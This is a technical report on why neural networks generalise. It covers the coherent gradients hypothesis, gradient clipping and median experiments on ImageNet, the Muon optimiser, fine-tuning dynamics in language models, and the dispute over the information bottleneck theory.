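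Depth can make the advantage much larger. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight in the six-weight model with a product of two factors, all starting at 0.01. As in the two-layer linear network, each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other factor. With four training examples, the private factors grow exponentially at a quarter of the shared factors' rate. While the shared factors grow a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, the private ones grow by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, to 0.03. Each private weight, the product of two such factors, is then about 0.001 instead of 0.2, so the error on a new example falls from 20% of the correct value to about 0.1%.

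This argument requires a shared direction that can fit all the examples. Suppose someone reverses 10 of the 100 labels in the linear model, leaving 90 examples labelled 1 and 10 labelled −1. At zero training error, the shared feature contributes 0.77 to every prediction. The private features contribute the remaining 0.23 for each correctly labelled example and −1.77 for each mislabelled one. The model has memorised all ten errors, but it still predicts the right sign for a new example, which has none of these private features and so gets a prediction of 0.77.

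*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* calls this kind of harmless memorisation benign overfitting, and adds that memorising can even help. A penguin differs from other birds in many ways, so a network that memorises it as an exception can keep a simpler rule for the other birds.

In real networks, the private directions of different examples overlap, so fitting a mislabelled photograph changes the predictions for similar photographs. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that test error rose as they randomised more labels. As the network fits the examples that have much in common, their gradients shrink, and the remaining examples dominate the average gradient. Chatterjee and Zielinski see this as a reason why early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every example, often improves generalisation.

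### Why random labels take longer to learn

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, calculated how shared structure affects learning in linear networks with small initial weights. They compared noisy labels from a "teacher" network with only a few modes to random labels of the same overall size. Randomising the labels spreads the signal over many weak modes, each of which the network learns slowly.

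For example, a noiseless teacher with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a single mode of strength 10 has a total squared strength of 100. Random labels of the same size spread this total over 50 modes, with strengths from about 0.4 to 2.4. If every mode starts at 0.001, the halfway-time formula in the previous section gives 0.46 units of time for the teacher's mode, 1.6 for the strongest random mode and 7.3 for the weakest. The network takes between 3.5 and 16 times as long to learn the random modes, but it does learn them. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that random labels increase training time by only a small constant factor.

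When the labels contain both signal and noise, the network learns the teacher's strong modes first, and training and test error fall together. It then starts to learn the modes that consist of noise, so training error keeps falling while test error rises. The lowest test error depends mostly on the strengths of the teacher's modes and hardly at all on the size of the trained network. Some teacher modes are too weak to detect in the training data, but the network can sometimes still learn them if it trains at the same time on a related task with a stronger signal.

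In simulations, nonlinear networks behaved similarly but started overfitting earlier. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise can "stow away" on strong modes the network has already learned. If so, the parts of the data that examples don't share are at less of a disadvantage in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

The calculation also depends on the optimiser, which turns gradients into updates. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, which rescales the update to each weight matrix so that all the update's independent directions have about the same strength. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns every mode at the same speed, so the weakest modes are fully learned first.

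They tested the consequences with a small linear network that had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input formats into output vectors through seven separate output layers. It trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of input format and output layer. With ordinary gradient descent, it also gave correct answers for the other 35. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 combinations just as well but did poorly on the rest, because it had memorised each combination separately.

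This supports the third step of the hypothesis, because the network stopped finding the common structure when the optimiser no longer favoured strong directions. But Dragutinović and colleagues mention that developers used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, a large language model. If networks trained with Muon generalise well in practice, a preference for strong directions cannot be the only reason that networks generalise.

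### Whether the hypothesis is circular

The first step would be trivially true if "similar examples" just meant examples with similar gradients. Chatterjee gives no separate definition, but he explains that similarity depends on the network's parameters and changes during training. At a random starting point, two images that differ in the brightness of a few pixels are similar in this sense, while an image and a shifted copy of it may not be. Training gradually replaces this crude similarity with one suited to the task. Chatterjee acknowledges that this makes the hypothesis hard to test directly.

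The form of the gradient gives "similar" some independent meaning. For one layer, an example's gradient has the entries δᵢ × aⱼ, where a is the layer's input and δ shows how the loss changes with the layer's output. If we multiply the gradients of two examples entry by entry and add up the results, we get

agreement between gradients = (a · a′) × (δ · δ′)

where the dots stand for the same operation on the lists a and δ. Two gradients therefore agree when the examples produce similar inputs to the layer and call for similar corrections to its output. Two similar images of a 7 meet both conditions. If one of them has the wrong label, the inputs still match but the corrections conflict, so each update undoes part of the other. In the first layer, a is the image itself, so this part of the similarity comes from the data alone. In later layers, both factors depend on what the network has already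 learned.

Another response is to drop the word "similar" and claim only that real data produce coherent gradients, which lead to generalisation. This claim could be false, so it isn't circular, but it comes close to restating what it should explain. If the gradients of a training example and a new example agree, a small enough step on the first lowers the loss on the second. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related measure, stiffness, in these terms. Measuring agreement with new examples therefore amounts to measuring generalisation one update at a time, much as the prequential code measures it over a whole run.

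An explanation of generalisation has to predict it from something else. Lampinen and Ganguli can do this for linear networks because they can calculate the strengths of the modes from the data before training. Chatterjee has no comparable calculation for deep networks, but his hypothesis does predict the effects of changing the data or the training method. Wrong labels should make examples less alike by any reasonable measure and so slow learning, and suppressing private directions should reduce memorisation.

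The similarity between examples depends on the network's initial weights as well as on the data. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a small network with two hidden units, only one of which received the shared feature. When the output weight of the other unit started ten or twenty times larger, the network still came to rely mostly on the unit with the shared feature. When that weight started large enough, though, the other unit remained dominant and the network generalised poorly from the same data.

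The same network shows that high coherence does not always mean a network is learning something general. When the four training examples had no feature in common, the m-coherence was 1 in the first layer, where the network memorised them. In the second layer it was 4, the maximum, because all four examples required the same change to the output weights. Averaging coherence over the whole network can therefore hide memorisation in one layer.

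### Shared cues that mislead

Examples can reinforce each other's updates by sharing a cue that is useless elsewhere. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that indicated the class. Thousands of images shared both the shape of a digit and the position of a pixel, and either was enough to classify them. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, because it learned the shapes first. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent relied mostly on the pixel and did worse than Muon.

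Gradient descent thus favoured the stronger cue, whether or not that cue would hold in other images. The link between stability and generalisation covers only new examples from the same source, where the pixel still predicts the right answer, so this result does not contradict it.

In a small training set, examples can also share a cue by accident. Suppose each example has a million yes-or-no features unrelated to its label. With ten examples, each feature has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of matching all ten labels, so about 1,000 will match. The examples would reinforce each other's updates on these features, although none of them helps with new cases. With 40 examples, the expected number of matches drops to about one-millionth. Agreement among gradients is therefore good evidence of a real regularity only when there are enough examples to rule out coincidence.

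### Coherence and compression

The same calculation shows how coherence can relate to compression. Picking out one of a million features takes about 20 bits, and a feature that predicts a yes-or-no label perfectly saves one bit per example. Stating the feature takes more bits than it saves if ten examples share it, but shortens the description by about 20 bits if 40 do. In this case, the number of examples that makes coincidence unlikely is also enough to shorten the description.

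Decision trees partly inspired the hypothesis. A decision tree classifies examples through a series of questions about their features. If the examples have something in common, a few questions are enough, but with random labels the tree needs a separate branch for almost every example. Chatterjee suggests that gradient descent likewise uses common patterns where it can and otherwise fits examples individually. One can count the bits needed to write down a tree, but the hypothesis provides no such count for a neural network.

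For deep networks, the connection is still only an analogy. Coherence reflects how many examples support a change to the parameters, but not how many bits are needed to describe that change. If all the examples had the same gradient, made up of a million arbitrary numbers, the coherence would be 1, yet the gradient could take millions of bits to write down. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave open whether their argument can explain why networks seem to learn functions with short descriptions first.

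Stability is more closely related to the mutual information between the parameters and the training data. If replacing one example changes the parameters by less than the random noise in training, the parameters contain little information about that example. This limits only what the network stores about individual examples, so a rule that all of them support could still be long.

A rule can also be short without producing coherent gradients. With the secret parities described earlier, every training example follows the same short rule, but the examples do not reinforce each other's updates towards it.

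## Experimental tests of constructive updates

According to the coherent gradients hypothesis, networks generalise because updates from related examples add up. To test this causal claim, researchers have to change the data or the update rule, keep everything else fixed and see whether memorisation changes. Measuring how well gradients agree and comparing this with how well networks generalise can only show a correlation. Researchers can also train a network on one example and check its predictions for others, which shows directly whether an update is constructive. Chatterjee and his colleagues published most of the interventions between 2020 and 2022, all on image classifiers. More recent work also covers language models.

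### Making examples less alike

Chatterjee made examples less alike by randomly shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the MNIST training images. Some shuffled labels were still correct by chance, so about 55% of all labels were correct when 50% were shuffled.

Label noise should slow training, because it makes gradients less coherent and the loss then falls more slowly. The network should also learn the correctly labelled images before the wrongly labelled ones, because the correctly labelled images still have much in common. Both predictions held, although the network eventually fitted every label at every noise level.

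Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, found the same pattern on ImageNet with the image classifiers ResNet-18, Inception-V3 and VGG-13. The wrongly labelled images also took longer to learn when there were more of them, which the hypothesis had not clearly predicted. Zielinski and colleagues suspected that features learned from correct labels help a network memorise wrong ones. They tested this with a ResNet-18 that had already learned the true labels, retraining it on entirely random ones. It reached 90% training accuracy after 62 passes through the data, compared with 81 for a network that started from random parameters, so shared structure can speed up memorisation too.

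These experiments changed only the labels, so they show that wrong labels slow learning. But they do not distinguish the hypothesis from alternative explanations, because a network biased towards short descriptions for some other reason would also learn random labels less easily.

### Clipping outlying gradients

A more specific test changes the update rule. For each parameter, Chatterjee took the per-example gradients from a batch of 100 images and replaced the c largest with the next largest value and the c smallest with the next smallest. This is winsorisation, a standard way to limit outliers. Suppose one image gives a parameter a gradient of 5 and the other 99 give 0. The ordinary average is 0.05, but with c = 1 the 5 becomes 0 and the parameter does not change. If all 100 images give 0.05, winsorisation has no effect.

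He trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units for 60,000 updates at each noise level, with c set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When c was 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, so there was little sign that the network had memorised the incorrect labels. Larger values of c slowed overfitting further.

With c = 8, however, the network also failed to learn some of the correct labels. Under heavy clipping, both training and test accuracy peaked and then declined. Chatterjee's partial explanation was that clipped updates no longer reliably lower the loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski later suggested that growth in the shared directions might be reinforcing itself, but were not sure.

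Networks trained on MNIST's true labels generalise so well that clipping has little overfitting to remove, but there is more on CIFAR-10. Zielinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 and clipped up to four values at each end. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed as they clipped more, and light clipping hardly changed test accuracy. With random labels, clipping two values at each end was enough to stop the network from learning the training set.

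### Medians on ImageNet

Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which is too slow for ImageNet. Zielinski and colleagues instead split each batch into three groups, averaged the gradients within each group and updated every parameter with the median of the three averages. A quirk of one image affects only one group, so the three averages for a parameter might be 0, 0 and 0.02, and their median is 0. A pattern common to all three groups might produce an average of 0.02 in each, so the median is also 0.02.

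A faster version takes the median over the current batch and the two before it. It ran within 1% of the speed of ordinary training, while the three-group version was about 30% slower. As a control, Zielinski and colleagues averaged the three batches instead of taking the median. This behaved almost exactly like ordinary training, so pooling three batches does not explain the median's effect.

The experiments with medians used only ResNet-18. When half the ImageNet labels were random, ordinary training fitted both the correct and the wrong labels. Training with the rolling median reached good accuracy on the correct labels but did not learn the wrong ones.

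Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the experiment with a larger network, ResNet-50, and replaced images with random noise instead of changing labels. They trained for 90 passes and used the three-group median. These are the gaps between training and test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training images replaced by noise | Ordinary average | Median of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.15 | 43.34 |
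| Half | 77.13 | 25.90 |
| All | Memorised the training set | Learned nothing |

The gaps between training and test accuracy also limit how much test accuracy can have changed. With half the images replaced, ordinary training reached 100% on the training set, so its test accuracy was about 23%. The median reached less than 50% on the training set, so its test accuracy was below about 24%. The gap therefore shrank by 51 points, while test accuracy rose by one point at most. Almost all of the reduction in the gap came from not memorising noise, and memorising it had evidently done little harm to test accuracy. On real images, test accuracy rose by at most about four points.

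This experiment is good causal evidence that a network needs contributions from small numbers of examples to memorise. The median specifically removes such rare contributions. It reduces normally distributed noise less than averaging does, since the median of three values has about 0.45 times the variance of a single value, compared with 0.33 times for the mean. But the experiment does not show that shared contributions cause generalisation, because nobody removed them.

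Another possible explanation is that medians are simply a poor way to minimise the loss, since a median is not the gradient of the loss. Any such handicap would probably affect the hardest examples first. Zielinski and colleagues did find training less stable with medians, especially with little label noise. The control with averages cannot rule this explanation out, because averaging three batches is not a handicap. A better control would add a different handicap, such as random noise in the updates, and compare the networks once they had learned the correct labels equally well.

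### Easy and hard examples

Some images in a real dataset take longer to learn than others, so one can also test the hypothesis without random data. Zielinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet until it classified half the training images correctly. They called those images easy and the rest hard. After doing this from eight different random starts, they could count how often each image came out as hard. Then they trained with the rolling median:

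| Times an image came out as hard | Number of images | Training accuracy with the rolling median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328,400 | 99.15% |
| 4 | 60,389 | 94.46% |
| 7 | 99,056 | 86.61% |
| 8 | 422,014 | 61.01% |

Ordinary training learned all the images, while the median learned about 84% of the whole set, including the difficulty levels left out of the table. Images that were hard all eight times made up a third of the set but about 81% of the failures. The hypothesis predicts this because a hard image should depend more on gradient directions that few other images share, but a general handicap would have a similar effect.

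In another experiment, they trained new networks on 500,000 easy or 500,000 hard images and tested them on other images of both kinds:

| Trained on | Accuracy on easy test images | Accuracy on hard test images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 85% | 17% |
| Hard images | 44% | 21% |

Easy images therefore generalise to each other much better than hard ones. This is partly because Zielinski and colleagues chose the easy test images from those that a similar network had already classified correctly when half trained.

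They also used these results to question the idea that training tries simple functions first and refines them. The network trained on hard images classified only 44% of easy images correctly, and Chatterjee and Zielinski found only 17% with ResNet-50 and a different selection of images. The idea might imply that hard images lie close to the boundaries between classes, in which case a network that had learned those boundaries should have no trouble with easy images. The results count against only this version of the idea, because hard images might instead be ambiguous or mislabelled, and then they would be a poor guide to the boundaries.

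The best evidence that an example's difficulty depends on other examples came from training on one image at a time. Chatterjee and Zielinski found no significant difference in the number of updates needed to fit a single easy image and a single hard one. Easy images trained faster only alongside many others. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that easy images train faster just because their individual gradients are larger.

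Two other studies provide similar evidence but report only associations. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, found that every layer learns preferentially from examples that share features. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, used a stricter definition of memorisation, which compares networks trained with and without a given example. They found that networks tend to learn less memorised examples earlier.

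### Coherence over a training run

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured m-coherence, roughly the number of examples that one example's update helps, while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In a sample of 50,000 images, m-coherence started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1 at the end. When they replaced the images with random noise, m-coherence usually stayed below 5. In a separate run with half the labels random, m-coherence was higher for the correctly labelled images than for the wrongly labelled ones.

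Even at an m-coherence of 40, the average gradient is only about 3% as long as a typical per-example gradient. This shared part can still guide training because the rest of each example's gradient largely cancels when a batch is averaged. These runs used batches of 4,096, and the average of that many unrelated gradients is 1/64, or 1.6%, as long as a typical one. The shared part is therefore almost twice as long as the random remainder. At an m-coherence of 5, the shared part is about 0.9% as long as a typical per-example gradient, so it is shorter than the remainder.

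Some of the measurements do not fit a simple story in which high coherence means generalisation:

- Coherence rose and then fell on random data as well as on real data, so Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute this shape to the process of fitting, not to generalisation.
- In the first few updates, coherence could be very high even on random data, because every example pushed the network away from a poor starting point.
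- AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached an m-coherence of about 40 on random images, as high as ResNet-50 on real ones.

AlexNet's peak on real images was still more than twice as high, and came earlier. Chatterjee and Zielinski then examined the layers separately and found that the first had an m-coherence of about 1 on random images but not on real ones. The first layer was apparently memorising the noise while later layers kept the average high, as in the small two-unit network described earlier. This is plausible, but they looked at individual layers only after the overall result had failed to match the prediction, and the hypothesis does not predict which layer should matter.

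*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* describes experiments that increased the size of the initial weights until networks memorised the training set but made little progress on test data. The gradients of different examples also became less aligned. The experiments show that the initial weights caused the change in generalisation, but not whether the misalignment contributed to it or was a side effect.

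One can also measure agreement for individual parameters. In 2020, Jinlong Liu and colleagues defined a parameter's gradient signal-to-noise ratio as the squared mean of its per-example gradients divided by their variance. If this ratio is r, the parameter's coherence is r/(1 + r), so each measure determines the other. They derived, under several approximations, that higher ratios during training are associated with a smaller generalisation gap, and reported that training produces high ratios in deep networks but not in shallow models. The link between high ratios and generalisation is again an association, although the derivation gives a reason to expect it.

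### When a few hard examples dominate

The fall in coherence at the end of training raises a serious objection, which is that the account may hold only early in training, while later updates mostly fit a few hard examples. Suppose 950 of 1,000 examples share one gradient direction and each of the other 50 has its own. Let the length of each gradient be one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When all the probabilities are 0.5, the shared direction accounts for 99.99% of the fall in loss, and the m-coherence is about 900. Once the 950 have reached 0.999 and the 50 are still at 0.5, the shared direction accounts for only 7%, and the m-coherence is about 1.

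Chatterjee's own measurements support the objection. He recorded the gradients of 400 MNIST images for 600 weights and calculated how much the correctly and wrongly labelled images each contributed to the fall in loss. With 25% or 50% label noise, the correctly labelled images contributed more at first, but this reversed after a few updates and the wrongly labelled images contributed more for most of the run. With 75% noise, the wrongly labelled images contributed more throughout, because there were so many of them. The reversal disappeared when he reassigned the images to the two groups at random, so it was probably not an accident of sampling.

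Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that the hypothesis predicts this, and their explanation of early stopping relies on it. They also argue that late updates need not undo what the network has learned, because the gradients of wrongly labelled examples are too weak to interfere with those of many similar examples. On ImageNet with true labels, test accuracy rose and then stayed level while the network kept fitting the remaining training images. With wrong labels, test accuracy peaked and then fell, and it fell further when more labels were wrong. Zielinski and colleagues suggest that some wrong labels are consistent with each other by chance, so the network learns false patterns that also affect its predictions on new images.

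The reply is most convincing when the hard examples are consistent with the easy ones. Even then, coherence explains how the network found the shared structure but not why fitting the last examples did so little harm. In the linear models of the previous section, the shared features had removed most of the error before the private weights grew. A theory still needs to show that something similar happens in deep networks.

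### How one update changes other predictions

One way to test whether updates help each other is to make a single update and measure how other predictions change. Fort and colleagues did this in 2019 using stiffness, which measures how much two examples' gradients agree. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, the pattern of stiffness reflected those groups. Stiffness also depended on the distance between inputs, and an update affected predictions for nearby inputs but had little effect beyond a certain distance.

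He and Su (2020) studied a similar property, which they called local elasticity. They measured how much training on one image changes the prediction for another, relative to the change for the first image. If training on a photograph of a cat changes the network's output for that photograph by 0.5, for another cat by 0.2 and for a truck by 0.02, the ratios are 0.4 for the other cat and 0.04 for the truck. Nonlinear networks showed local elasticity but linear classifiers did not. He and Su used the ratios to separate classes of images in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

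Elasticity measures the size of an update's effect, not whether it helps. An update on a cat labelled as a truck would also change the predictions for other cats, but in the wrong direction. Stiffness takes direction into account. For both measures, the effect of a single update is causal, since one can compare the predictions before and after it, but the link to how well the finished network generalises is still an association.

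Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland extended this approach to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). They split the effect of training on one example on the model's answer to another into three factors: the model's current predictions for that other answer, how similarly the model processes the two examples, and how far its prediction was from the answer it was trained on. They use these factors to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations. After training on the answer to one question, a model may wrongly use phrases or facts from it to answer a different question.

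They also describe a "squeezing effect" in preference tuning, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an update lowers the third. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and the most likely answer gains most of what the others lose. If the update acts directly on the scores behind the probabilities, with a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer loses about half its probability, though the update did not target it. Repeated updates like this can make even the preferred answer less likely, so updates from closely related examples are not always constructive.

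### The signal channel and the reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to explain generalisation by adding up these cross-example effects over a whole training run. They start from the tangent kernel, a table that shows how strongly a small update on each training example would change the network's output on every other. For a single output and squared error, a small step changes the output on example i by

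−learning rate × average over j of (kernel entry for i and j × error on example j)

If the table never changes, the network belongs to the fixed-kernel class described earlier and cannot learn new features, as the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out. Litman and Guo let the table change as the network learns.

Litman and Guo divide the possible patterns of error across the training set into a signal channel, which contains the patterns that training reduces, and a reservoir, which contains those it leaves unchanged. Suppose the training set contains the same photograph twice, once with the target +1 and once with −1. The network has to give both copies the same output, so it settles at 0 and is wrong by 1 in opposite directions. The two gradients cancel, so the parameters don't change. This error is in the reservoir, and it cannot affect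 any test prediction because it never changes the parameters. Litman and Guo prove that the same holds for every pattern in the reservoir.

The proof is sound but covers less than it may seem to. Under Litman and Guo's formula for squared error, a pattern belongs to the signal channel if training has removed any of it, whether it was real structure or noise. A network that has fitted every random label exactly therefore has nothing left in the reservoir. They explain benign overfitting by noise in the reservoir, but this can work only for noise that the network has not fitted, and the puzzle was why noise does so little harm after a network has fitted it.

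They make a separate argument about noise in the signal channel. If 10,000 updates each move a prediction by one unit in the same direction, the prediction moves 10,000 units. If each update picks one of the two directions at random, the prediction typically ends up only about 100 units from where it started. Real structure moves predictions in a consistent direction, so its effect should outgrow that of random fluctuations between batches.

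However, a wrongly labelled image that appears in every pass pushes in much the same direction each time. The theorem shows that this effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. For 50,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.4%. To prove this, Litman and Guo assume that replacing a couple of examples hardly changes the relevant gradients. This assumption is a form of stability, which is close to what a theory of generalisation has to explain.

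In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, so the network was far from the fixed-kernel case. A formula still predicted the changes in test outputs from the changes in training outputs, with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. The formula is exact for squared error and very small steps. But computing it requires gradients from the completed run, including those on the test inputs, so it does not predict in advance which datasets a network will generalise on.

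The theory also leads to a new update rule, which makes it possible to intervene. For each parameter in a batch of b examples, the rule allows an update only if

(mean gradient)² > variance of the gradients / (b − 1)

This is the same as requiring the product of two different examples' gradients to be positive on average. Suppose four examples give a parameter gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 1 and the variance is 3, so the two sides are equal and the parameter does not move. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 0, so the parameter moves. The rule is a threshold on the signal-to-noise ratio within the batch. In practice, the program uses a running estimate of the variance, so it does not need each example's gradient separately.

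Litman and Guo compared the rule with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on three tasks:

| Task | AdamW | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97, updates to reach 95% test accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Solving a physical equation from noisy starting data, updates to reach a set accuracy | 2.4 times as many | Baseline |
| Preference tuning with 30% of the preferences swapped, final accuracy | 56.6% | 64.1% |

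The first task is a standard example of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. These results go beyond the median experiments because the networks generalised better or sooner, as well as memorising less. They support the claim that agreement between examples is a useful guide to choosing updates. However, the rule also makes updates smaller overall, which could itself reduce overfitting. Step size is a less likely explanation for the result on the physical equation, because Litman and Guo gave AdamW the best learning rate they could find. In preference tuning, the model also stayed about three times closer to the original, as expected if it had simply moved less.

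### Separating memorised directions after training

If shared and private directions differ during training, they may leave different traces in the finished network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues looked for such traces in the loss curvature of language models and image classifiers, which is how sharply the loss bends as the parameters move in a given direction. A single memorised example can have high curvature along its own direction, but averaging over many examples dilutes it. Suppose one example in 100 has a curvature of 10 in a private direction where the others have zero, and all 100 have a curvature of 1 in a shared direction. The average curvature is then 0.1 in the private direction and 1 in the shared one.

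Merullo and colleagues ran each model on a dataset, estimated the average curvature in its MLP layers and split the weight matrices into components ordered by curvature. When they deleted the low-curvature components, the language models recited much less memorised text, although the researchers had not specified which passages to remove. The models largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text, but they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text.

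This intervention on the trained model shows that recitation depends on the low-curvature components, but not how training put the memorised text there. The loss of arithmetic ability also does not fit easily into a simple division between shared rules and private facts, because the rules of arithmetic apply to countless examples. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions that few other tasks use. High average curvature along a direction means only that many examples are sensitive to it. Their gradients may point in opposite directions along it, so curvature does not directly measure coherence.

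### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Most of the interventions weaken directions that few examples support. To test the other part of the hypothesis, an experiment would weaken the directions that many examples share and measure whether generalisation suffers. It would have to slow movement in those directions without blocking it, because a blocked network couldn't reach the general solution, and every theory would then predict failure. A control run would slow the same amount of movement in other directions, and both networks would train until they fitted the data equally well.

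If constructive updates cause generalisation, the network with slower shared directions should memorise more and predict new examples less accurately. Slowing those directions should have much less effect if networks learn simple functions because these occupy most of the parameter space that fits the data. The small linear network trained with simplified Muon is an early version of this test. Muon removed the advantage of strong directions, and the network memorised. The same comparison in a deep network on natural data would be much more informative.

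Separating constructive updates from a preference for short descriptions requires a different experiment. One could add a faint pattern to the images of a class, either regular stripes or a fixed arrangement of random dots. The stripes take few bits to describe, while the dots take thousands. In a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, two patterns of equal strength give equally strong gradients as long as neither overlaps with the rest of the image. If more images contain the dots, constructive updates should make the network learn the dots first, whereas a learner that preferred short programs should favour the stripes. Description length would have to be measured in a language fixed in advance, because a measure based on how quickly the network learns each pattern, like the one Marty and colleagues used, would make the two explanations agree by definition.

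## Whether compression comes late in training

This report has so far described learning as taking in information: regularities one after another, and eventually the quirks of single examples. Some researchers instead describe a network that first takes in too much information, then spends most of its training discarding what it does not need. If that were generally true, generalisation might depend less on the order in which a network learns regularities than on what it later discards.

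### Representations, labels and parameters

The code lengths in earlier sections measure either the labels or the network's parameters, but the claim about late compression was originally about the network's internal representations. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers its units output for that input. Training compresses the representations if the layer ends up giving nearly the same list for inputs that used to produce different ones, such as photographs of two different cats.

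A network's representations can discard information about the input without any compression of its parameters. A network that has memorised random labels gives almost the same output for every training image labelled "ship", whatever the image shows. Its last layer has discarded almost everything except the label, but its parameters store the labels of all the training images. Conversely, a network that only rotates its input by a simple angle has a short description, but its representations keep every detail of the input.

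### The information bottleneck

Mutual information, used earlier to measure how much the parameters reveal about the training data, can also measure how much a layer reveals about its input. If the input is one of eight equally likely pictures, four of cats and four of dogs, a layer that gives each picture its own representation carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the picture and 1 bit about the label. A layer that separates only cats from dogs still carries 1 bit about the label but only 1 bit about the picture, because it has discarded the 2 bits that don't help predict the label.

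The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, favours the second layer. With X for the input, Y for the label and Z for the representation, it looks for the representation that minimises

I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

where I stands for mutual information and β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. With β = 2, the detailed layer scores 3 − 2 = 1, the layer that separates cats from dogs scores 1 − 2 = −1, and a layer that ignores its input scores 0.

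In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks move towards this goal in two phases. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) summarises the first as a fitting phase, in which a layer gains information about the input. In the much longer compression phase that follows, the layer loses the information about the input that does not help to predict the label. The result was surprising because the loss function contains no term that rewards compression, and *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that the networks were trained without regularisation. On a smaller training set, the compression phase was shorter and the layers lost useful information too.

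Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in training. Once the loss is low, the gradients of different batches mostly point in different directions, so the weights drift at random in ways that hardly affect the loss. This drift acts like noise and obscures irrelevant details of the input. They also argued that compression causes generalisation. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), the theory implies that discarding one bit improves generalisation as much as doubling the training data. For example, if a layer sorts inputs into four groups instead of eight, the network has twice as many training examples for learning each group's label.

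That argument works if the groups are fixed before anyone sees the labels. But a network forms its groups during training, and the network that memorised random labels sorted its training images into ten perfect groups that were useless for new images.

### Where the compression phase came from

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed every part of the account. Starting from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code, they reproduced the two phases. When they replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, as the blog post *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017) describes.

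To see why, suppose a single unit multiplies its input by a weight and then applies the activation function. We give it the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and sort its outputs into bins of width 0.1. This is a version of the method Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used to estimate information. If all four outputs fall into different bins, the unit carries 2 bits of information about its input, and if they all fall into one bin, it carries none.

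| Weight | tanh outputs | Bits with tanh | Bits with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050, 0.100, 0.149, 0.197 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.83 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.999, 1.000, 1.000 | 0 | 2 |

(The output shown as 0.100 is slightly below 0.1.) As the weight grows, the tanh unit goes through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, although it has no task to learn. Its outputs level off near 1 and end up together in the last bin. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading apart.

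The ReLU networks generalised about as well as the tanh ones, so compression was not necessary for generalisation. Saxe and colleagues also obtained the same phases when every update used the full training set, which removes the randomness of batches, so the compression did not come from random drift.

They also tested inputs that were only partly relevant to the task. The networks did discard information about the irrelevant part, but they did so while fitting the data, and the total information about the input could rise throughout training. This agrees better with steady learning than with two phases. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), a survey, points out that the experiments show a compression phase at the end of training is not universal, but leave open whether networks compress at all.

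### Why the information is hard to measure

In the table, the tanh unit with a weight of 2 still gives four different outputs. Anyone who could read them to enough decimal places would recover the input exactly, so the unit itself loses no information, and the loss comes only from grouping its outputs into bins.

The same is true of whole layers. A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation, and two different images almost never produce exactly the same list of numbers. For 50,000 different images, the representation therefore carries log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits about which image it was, both before and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite. To get a finite number that changes during training, researchers have to sort the outputs into bins or add noise that the network does not have,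 and the result depends on the bin width or the amount of noise. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the compression in tanh networks as a product of injected randomness, not a real loss of information.

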